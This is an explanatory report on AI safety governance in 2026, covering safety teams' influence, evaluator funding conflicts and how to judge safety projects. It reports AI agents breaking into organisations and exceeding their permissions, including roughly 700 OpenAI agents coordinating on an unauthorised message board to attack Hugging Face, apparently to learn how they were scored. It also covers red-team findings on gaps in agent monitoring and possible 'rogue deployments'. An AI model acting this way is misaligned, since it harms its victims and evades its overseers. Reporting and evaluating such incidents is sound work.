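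No public incident involving this model had forced OpenAI to act. Competition would ordinarily have pushed it to release the model, and Anthropic was still releasing new models. Without the tests, OpenAI's managers might not have known about the fault until customers found it, so the people who ran the tests and warned about the fault probably changed the decision.

Circumstances also helped the safety staff, however. The fault was close to the one behind the summer's break-ins, so managers would have been readier to listen and more afraid of being sued. It was also a commercial problem, because a bank doesn't want an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. The case shows that safety staff can delay a product when their evidence is clear and the fault would also upset customers. A model that served its customers well but had a hidden longer-term danger would be a harder test of their influence.

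Nor does it show that safety researchers at OpenAI were secure, given the three disputed dismissals that autumn.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its staff had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, nine days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks).

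The incidents explain the pause, but somebody had to look for them first. KTVU reports that Google disclosed similar break-ins by its Gemini model about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A review that finds such incidents before a journalist does is a form of influence, even if a rival's scandal prompted it.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later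 models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

Besides announcing the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over a few months, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. It was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In March, Olson had counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so the transfers might roughly double that number, though they include security jobs that her count may have left out.

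Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The old pledge covered a similar situation, but Anthropic now decides each time whether to wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

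The delay also didn't obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may explain the rise, since the same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Companies also have a commercial reason to protect their models' weights from theft.

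Amodei, rather than any safety team, may have made the difference. He had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI companies needed to slow down as well as invest in preventing harm. If he reached that view without his safety staff, they did not influence this decision, even though the company was cautious. More likely they supplied some of the evidence that convinced him, but the public record doesn't show how much.

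Safety-minded people can also affect companies they never join. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff would push companies towards safety, although thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in. thezvi also thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

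Some employees seem to think they are losing arguments about safety. In late November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers doubted that the companies could safely release their most capable unreleased models, and some questioned whether to keep training stronger ones, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* says staff accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it was willing to slow down or postpone releases even if it lost money, Inc. Russia reported. The complaints show that safety concerns haven't settled every decision, but outsiders can't tell how often the researchers lost without knowing what they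 asked for and what managers did.

### How the scorecards work

Since outsiders can't watch these arguments, many rely on scorecards. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each area against fixed standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

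These are the overall grades that the Future of Life Institute published, with the grades for two of the areas:

| Company | Overall | Score | Previous grade (late 2025) | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
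| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, one expert raising one grade by a single step (about 0.3 points) would add about 0.007 to a company's score. Three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide to explain this way.

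The index measures what companies publish and promise much better than what they decide. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers the risk that AI could destroy humanity. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index reflects Anthropic's dropped pledge but not the Hugging Face breach or any of the pauses that followed.

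The experts' comments are more useful than the grades for judging safety teams' influence. The experts recommend that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. They also say it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. These comments show where safety staff would need to persuade someone more powerful, but not how often they succeed.

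### Records that would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a dated list of a safety team's recommendations, written before each decision, along with what managers did and why. The list would have to separate recommendations that require substantial money or time from those that require little. Suppose a team made 50 recommendations in a year, and 40 of them required almost no money or time. If managers followed those 40 and five of the other ten, they followed 90% of the recommendations overall but only half of the ones that required substantial money or time.

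Companies could also publish how much computing power each safety team requested and received, and the planned and actual release dates of every major model. OpenAI may already have some of the relevant data. It now uses a system called Control Room to track the computing jobs its models run and to stop dangerous ones quickly. If the system's records show who stopped each job and whether anyone overruled them, they would be better evidence of the safety staff's authority than the policy that grants it.

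Some of these records would reveal security weaknesses or product plans, so a company might wait a year to publish them or show them only to evaluators working inside it. Someone independent would still have to check them. In October, OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

A list of recommendations would also leave out advice that staff had learned not to give. Anonymous interviews with current and former employees could uncover some of it, especially if the interviewer asked them which tests or delays they had wanted but never proposed.

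## Can evaluators and charities be independent of AI companies' money?

Outside evaluators who check AI companies' claims need salaries, and much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies. A damaging report could therefore cost the evaluators' donors money, though this doesn't make the evaluators dishonest.

Critics often treat all ties to AI companies as one, although they work differently:

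| Tie | Example | How it could affect findings |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the company | Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it | The company can hire someone else next time |
| Payment by its shareholders | A foundation with Anthropic shares funds safety charities | A damaging report could shrink the foundation's wealth |
| Free use of models | AI companies let METR use their models for nothing | The company can withdraw the offer |
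| Personal ties | Evaluators, funders and company staff are friends, spouses or former colleagues | Criticism may hurt a friend or a future employer |

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is the clearest case of an AI company paying an evaluator directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that money for evaluators should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. A month later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said outside evaluators should have expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company,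 but Accenture isn't financially independent of Anthropic.

Apollo Research also charges the companies it evaluates. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should earn a market rate, as they do in older industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no grants or investment from those companies, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular result, but Apollo may still want to please the company to win its next contract.

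### Where the charitable money comes from

Coefficient Giving's main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving began as the foundation's grant-making arm. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had awarded $36 million to Redwood Research. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, almost half of it from October 2026. That is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. An organisation that relies so heavily on one donor would struggle to replace that donor.

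Anthropic's stock market listing could bring in many new donors. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the company's pledge would be worth $75 billion. The co-founders' pledges would be worth about $150 billion if each still owned about 1.8% of Anthropic at the listing, as Forbes had earlier estimated.

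Most of this money may go to other causes, and some of it may never arrive. But 1% of the co-founders' pledges would be $1.5 billion, and grantmakers now spend only hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan notes that this is a projection that The Next Web, which published the article, hadn't independently verified.

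Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, has said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits likely to do the reviewing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him and describes a related worry, that these donors will favour charities whose approach suits the AI industry. Even without coordination, a group that wanted to shut down Anthropic would get very little if most of these donors gave to groups they already admired.

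Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says this kind of bias already exists. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But a funder who sincerely thought a pause was a bad idea would also turn her down, so we can't infer the motive from the refusal alone.

METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule, under which it would take money from employees other than senior decision-makers as long as this made up less than half of its funding. The new rule doesn't mention foundations that own AI shares, and such foundations were at the centre of a dispute in September 2026.

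### The dispute over METR

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, announced that he had audited Anthropic's finances and wanted Congress to investigate. Bass (2026) argued as follows:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7 billion, into the Good Ventures Foundation.
2. That foundation pays for most of the network of organisations around METR, including METR's own funders.
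3. METR therefore can't afford to harm Anthropic, and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll."

His post drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it without checking whether it was true.

Moskovitz confirmed that the foundation holds the shares, but not what they are worth. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," he replied. Forbes had estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that is at most $7.7 billion, which Bass presented as the stake's known value.

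Bass also claimed that Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Its latest available tax filing shows total assets of $10.1 billion and doesn't name Anthropic. If that total includes the stake at $0.5 billion, an earlier Forbes estimate, and the other assets have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be about 45% of the portfolio. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, 0.8% of Anthropic would be worth $12 billion, or about 56%. So Bass may have been wrong in September and right by late November, but only if the foundation owns as much as Forbes thinks it might.

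Moskovitz responded to a charge of personal enrichment, but not to the concern that his foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Berger correctly pointed out that the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. But that separation matters little to a charity that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving and money from Good Ventures.

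The claim that this money supports METR is unverified. METR names many of its donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but METR says there are "many others" and gives no amounts. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large sum, about $17 million, through a scheme that pools donors' money.

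Another route for money from Anthropic's shareholders to METR is better documented. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. His donations may be a small part of METR's income, but they are probably the best place to start looking for a link between METR and Anthropic shares.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which contradicts the charge that it is on Anthropic's payroll. Bass's post doesn't identify any payment from Anthropic. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't put a dollar value on it.

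Even so, the incentive Bass describes could be large. If a METR report cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, a foundation with 0.8% of the shares would lose $120 million, more than the $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in six months. A foundation that cared only about its wealth would therefore prefer a lenient evaluator. But Bass gives no example of METR softening a finding, or of a donor asking it to.

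His claim about journalism is better supported. Coefficient Giving has recorded two awards totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors don't control its reporting. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, discloses the connection in its article about Anthropic's donors.

Personal ties are also easy to find. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Banning company payments wouldn't remove these ties, and refusing to hire anyone who has them would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

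### What OpenAI paid for

The argument about METR is mostly over what its donors might want. Epoch AI took money from an AI company and didn't disclose it at first. It released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. It acknowledged OpenAI's support only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models.

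OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI and later a co-founder of Mechanize, wrote on LessWrong that a contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

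When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This test and the one behind the December result used different versions of the model, amounts of computing power and sets of problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. But people who trusted the benchmark in November lacked information they needed to judge the December result.

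Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists its work for OpenAI, including two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, and says it invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Its finances are now easier to examine than METR's, even though it has more direct commercial ties.

### Evidence from pollution and medicine

The best experiment on who should pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

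For those factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded a limit, and the factories polluted less.

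This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can affect what they report. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. METR, like the reformed auditors, takes no fee from the company it evaluates, but the company still has to choose it, as with the old auditors. Apollo is both chosen and paid by the company, as the old auditors were, though its rules may protect it better than theirs did.

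Medical research provides more data on the effects of funding, but no experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review, done for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). By the first ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

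The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who looked only for sloppy methods would probably have missed the difference. For an AI evaluation, asking which tests a company wanted and which results nobody published may be as important as checking the methods.

Drug companies may sponsor more promising products, so the review can't show how much of the difference sponsorship caused. Neither study examined an evaluator whose donors own shares in the company it evaluates, so their evidence applies more directly to Accenture and Apollo than to METR.

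### The Hugging Face investigation as a test

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and each published a report. METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI would hardly have chosen this publicity, so the investigators evidently could publish embarrassing findings.

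But OpenAI had already admitted the breach, and published its own report on the same day. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." A better test would be whether a serious finding gets published when OpenAI disputes it and wants to keep it out of print.

The investigation is an even weaker test of Bass's charge that METR protects Anthropic, because a foundation with Anthropic shares might not mind seeing a rival embarrassed. METR's work on Anthropic is more relevant. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's published summary. In October, people from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several. The two projects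 don't suggest that METR went easier on Anthropic, though they weren't designed as a comparison.

Some alarming findings can also please a company. METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before might worry the public but appeal to investors. A report of a gap in Anthropic's monitoring is better evidence that METR is willing to criticise the company, because such a gap is more embarrassing.

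Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a joint METR study. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the study found that AI agents used inside frontier companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission. According to METR's announcements, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control but could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. So METR could reach a conclusion the companies disliked but might not be able to publish all of its reasons.

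### Proposed remedies

Companies could pay into a **pooled fund**, and a third party could choose and pay the evaluators. If five companies contributed equally and one left in protest, the evaluators would lose a fifth of that income, whereas they could lose all of it under a contract with a single company. Several companies could still threaten to leave together if contributions were voluntary, and companies that helped run the fund could appoint lenient evaluators. A compulsory fee would stop companies from withdrawing their money, but it would require a law.

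**Random assignment** would stop a company from picking an evaluator it liked. Reuters reported that experts were worried about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Gujarat had many auditors and standard ways to measure smoke, but few groups can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise. A random draw could assign biosecurity experts to look for hidden goals, or send an evaluator with ties to one company into its rival. The regulator could draw only from qualified groups without such ties, but that might leave just one candidate.

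A more practical lesson from Gujarat is to repeat some of the measurements. If a second group reran a few of METR's tests without knowing METR's results, a pattern of lenient findings would be easier to spot. The AI company would still have to give both groups access, and the two might have the same donors.

**Embedded evaluators**, such as the six METR employees at Anthropic, can see how a company reached a decision and which warnings it ignored. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The security specialist Jacob Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

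Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR relies on agreements with the company. Protos reported that one agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, was for eight weeks. People who share an office for months may also grow reluctant to embarrass one another. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on evaluators' access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, partly because information that matters to a risk assessment can also be a trade secret.

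A **public investigator** wouldn't need the company's consent. The experts in Common Dreams want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A public body would depend less on company money, but it would depend on politicians for its budget. California's legislature has advanced another approach, a framework for independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. If companies can choose and pay their own verifiers, the framework could recreate Gujarat's old system with better qualified auditors.

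**Disclosure** is easier than any of these, and evaluators could start without waiting for a law. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and readers may not know how much to discount a report because of it. Donors may also want privacy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality rules cover some information about funding and relationships with AI companies.

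METR could still publish what percentage of its income comes from each large donor, which of those donors own shares in an AI company, and how much it would have paid for the AI models it used for free. Good Ventures could publish the size of its Anthropic stake and how much money, if any, it or Coefficient Giving has sent to METR, directly or through a pooled fund. This information would settle most of the factual dispute with Bass, but not whether the money has influenced METR's work.

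## How to judge a given project, with worked cases

Donors and job-seekers have to choose between projects without all the public information they would like. A few funders and reviewers have explained how they choose, and outsiders can borrow from their methods.

### How funders and reviewers choose

Jaan Tallinn leaves most of the choice to other people. He developed a procedure for this with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs it. The instructions that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for its 2026 round describe these steps:

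1. A charity or company fills in one form, which also requests an early "speculation grant". People whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust decide whether to award it. Winning one guarantees a place in the round.
2. Twelve recommenders read the applications. Six are on the main track, and three each look for projects that promote freedom or fairness.
3. Each recommender estimates how much good a project's first dollar would do, and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more money. They discuss the estimates and revise them.
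4. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he values letting each recommender direct his money.
5. Software works out how to divide the money, and Tallinn makes the final decision. The process takes six to eight months.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar given to charity A does 10 units of good, and that each additional dollar does steadily less, reaching zero at $1 million. Charity B starts at 5 units and also reaches zero at $1 million. If the recommender has $800,000 to divide, A gets the first $500,000, because each of those dollars does more good there. After that, B gets two dollars for every one that goes to A, because the value of an additional dollar falls half as fast at B. A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000. At that point, the next dollar would do 4 units of good at either charity.

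Since each recommender directs part of the money, one enthusiast can get a project funded when everyone else is lukewarm. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes this as deliberate. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much can depend on who reads an application. The main track, which included Nate Soares of MIRI, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the three people on the freedom track recommended $1.56 million for it. To balance individual enthusiasm, the fund also allocated some of the money using a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 that way.

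A grant from this fund therefore shows that at least one informed person was keen on the project, but not that experts agreed. The people involved also know one another. Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was listed to receive $1.3 million.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, instead named the topics it wanted to fund. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, including tests of AI control and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others: language models designed to be easier to interpret, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence.

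Soares would probably have put that last topic first. Open Philanthropy itself thought it quite possible that every current approach would fail on a superintelligent system. It also said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the idea was bad or just unfamiliar to them.

Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who got further might have to connect their proposal to the danger that AI agents close to human ability develop their own goals, or the danger that today's safety methods stop working on systems far beyond human ability. The ARM Fund, a smaller grantmaker, asks for much the same thing in *Our grantmaking process*: a clear theory of change (the steps by which a project is supposed to reduce risk) and a track record. It will still fund a vaguer plan that looks good enough.

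A donor who has only published criteria still has to work out which charities meet them. According to *GiveWell for AI safety*, an essay on the difficulty of rating AI safety charities, Open Philanthropy and Longview published only criteria, while Larks and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed individual organisations.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has been a recommender for Tallinn's fund three times. He recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) that he struggled to find enough worthy applications in 2021, but in 2024 he had more than twice as many, and they were consistently better. The next edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), gives each organisation a confidence rating and estimates how much more money it could use.

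He admits he had no time to investigate most applicants properly, so a low rating often means only that he didn't get far. His top choice is Lightcone, although he sits on the board of its former parent organisation. He leaves out groups he considers a poor use of extra money without naming them, so readers can't tell whether a missing group was judged poor or never reviewed. He also warns donors that the obviously excellent projects probably have funding already, so the visible ones still asking for money are those other funders passed over. He advises people to back good work they know at first hand.

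Mowshowitz does check one of his past judgements against a result. In 2024, the AI Futures Project was the application he most wanted to fund, excluding those where he had a conflict of interest. A year later he reported that the US vice-president had read its scenario *AI 2027*. But he chose this success himself, and neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement nor Open Philanthropy's call compares earlier grants with their results. A fair test would take every grant from a given year and the applications that narrowly failed, and have people assess what each applicant achieved without knowing which were funded. Until somebody does that, a funder's approval is an informed opinion, and we don't know how often such opinions are right.

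### Seven questions

The procedure below is for someone with a few hours and no inside access. Someone giving away a large part of their savings should spend longer on it than someone giving $50.

1. **Which failure does the project address?** Look in its papers or research plan for a specific event, such as a model hiding a dangerous ability from its testers. People go wrong here by accepting a big word instead. "Alignment" can mean preventing an AI takeover or making a chatbot follow formatting instructions.

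2. **If it succeeds, what changes, and through whom?** Look for a company, agency or group of researchers that would use the result, and for signs that they want it. It is easy to mistake activity for effect. A charity might report that a former trainee wrote a memo for the White House, and not mention that the president did the opposite. Lobbying is especially hard to judge, since much of it happens in private, as a commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* points out.

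3. **Would somebody do the work anyway for profit?** Job advertisements and product pages show what companies already pay for. The common mistake is to treat a whole topic as covered because companies work on part of it. Banks will pay to stop an AI agent exceeding its permissions this year, but probably not to find out whether a much stronger agent would resist being switched off.

4. **Who gains capability from it?** Compare scores for one model before and after the method, and look at who uses the published code. A safety score can mislead if it rises with general capability anyway. The publications also won't show what staff do with their skills later, as when people left Epoch AI to found Mechanize.

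5. **Who pays, and who can stop publication?** Tax filings, grant lists and contract terms all help. Tallinn's fund, for example, recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, of which $428,000 depended on METR finding matching donations. That is small beside the $71 million in commitments that METR later reported. A promise of independence is weaker evidence. AISF's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for proposals from the AI Safety Fund, assures applicants that criticising its funders won't disqualify them. Finding a critic with a grant would be more convincing. The opposite mistake is to treat every financial tie as proof of bias.

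6. **What result would make the people running it stop?** The best evidence is a threshold that they wrote down before the experiment. A condition that no result could ever meet is worthless, and a clear one can still disappear, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did.

7. **What has it published, corrected or abandoned?** Look for negative results and closed projects as well as papers. Google DeepMind's decision to publish its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders counts in its favour. A spotless record may only mean that nobody outside has checked the work, and a long list of papers says little about whether anyone used them.

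Adding the answers up into a score doesn't make sense, because a project that addresses no real failure is useless even if it does well on everything else. The answers about failure, effect, profit and capability mostly help to show whether a project is useful. Its stopping rule and record help to show whether it is genuine, and its funding and publication rights show where co-option could begin.

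### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The only product it plans is a safe superintelligence. By August 2026 it had published no research, and its website had for most of that time held little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor, puts the site's length at 217 words and records an initial suspicion that somebody was squatting on the address.

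SSI has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI expected the money to give it ten times as much computing power within a year.

Ilya Sutskever's lab wants to solve the central problem in AI safety, but little else about the project is known. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying that the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". That could describe a safety project or an attempt to build a more intelligent machine.

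*Nvidia інвестує мільярди в стартап Іллі Суцкевера, який створює "безпечний" надрозумний ШІ*, a 24tv.ua article relaying TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia invested in Ilya Sutskever's startup after a rare look at its private research. This suggests that the research is promising for something, but Nvidia has a commercial reason to like work that needs many more chips, and no particular reason to check whether it makes anyone safer. Rumours about the startup's first model call for similar caution. In early August 2026, as 机器之心 recounts, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the startup planned to release a model that month. Later in August, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had already invested in the startup, announced that he had just gained access to the year's most important new model, but he didn't name it.

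Someone who counts only work on the hardest part of the problem would approve of the company's goal, but there is no research plan to test. People who favour frontier companies could point to a cautious founder with plenty of computing power, but the company has given other developers no method to adopt and has had no customers whose use of a model would reveal its faults. Someone who wants measured gains has nothing to measure. Critics of funding and power would see a handful of investors backing a technology that would affect everyone, with no outsider in a position to object.

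So the company can't yet get credit under any of the four views, though the reasons differ. Its silence isn't proof of bad faith, because publishing a shorter route to superintelligence, if Sutskever has found one, would help less careful developers. But outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects the public or the business. A donor or regulator would do best to treat it as a capabilities company until it shows otherwise. It could do so with evidence such as a safety plan or an outside evaluator's report, without revealing how its models work.

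### Goodfire

Goodfire sells interpretability, and its work on OpenAI's models during training is the clearest example of how that might reduce risk, because it could catch a specific failure and lead directly to a fix. If Goodfire found that a model was learning to deceive its testers, OpenAI could change the training before release.

The same tools could also show why a model keeps failing at algebra. Fixing that would be capabilities work, and a customer might well pay more for it. Outsiders can watch for this in Goodfire's published case studies and job advertisements. If most of them are about accuracy and cost, its customers are probably buying better models rather than safer ones.

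People disagree about whether being a company helps. *Don't default to nonprofit*, a general essay for founders, argues that charities can wait months to hear what their donors think, while companies get real-world feedback sooner. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* also favours companies, but reports repeated warnings from people in business that anyone who goes into it for direct impact should probably forget about it. Both could be true of Goodfire, because its customers will quickly tell it whether a tool works, but only for the problems they have noticed.

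Soares would like more interpretability research, so he might welcome the work without expecting it to make a superhuman system safe. People who value access to frontier models would rate Goodfire highest of the four cases, because it can study a model while there is still time to change it. Someone who wants measured gains would need Goodfire to find faults in a model that simpler tests miss, and to show that fixing them did more than raise the model's general ability. Critics of funding would check whether a frontier company owns shares in Goodfire and ask whether a customer can keep a finding secret.

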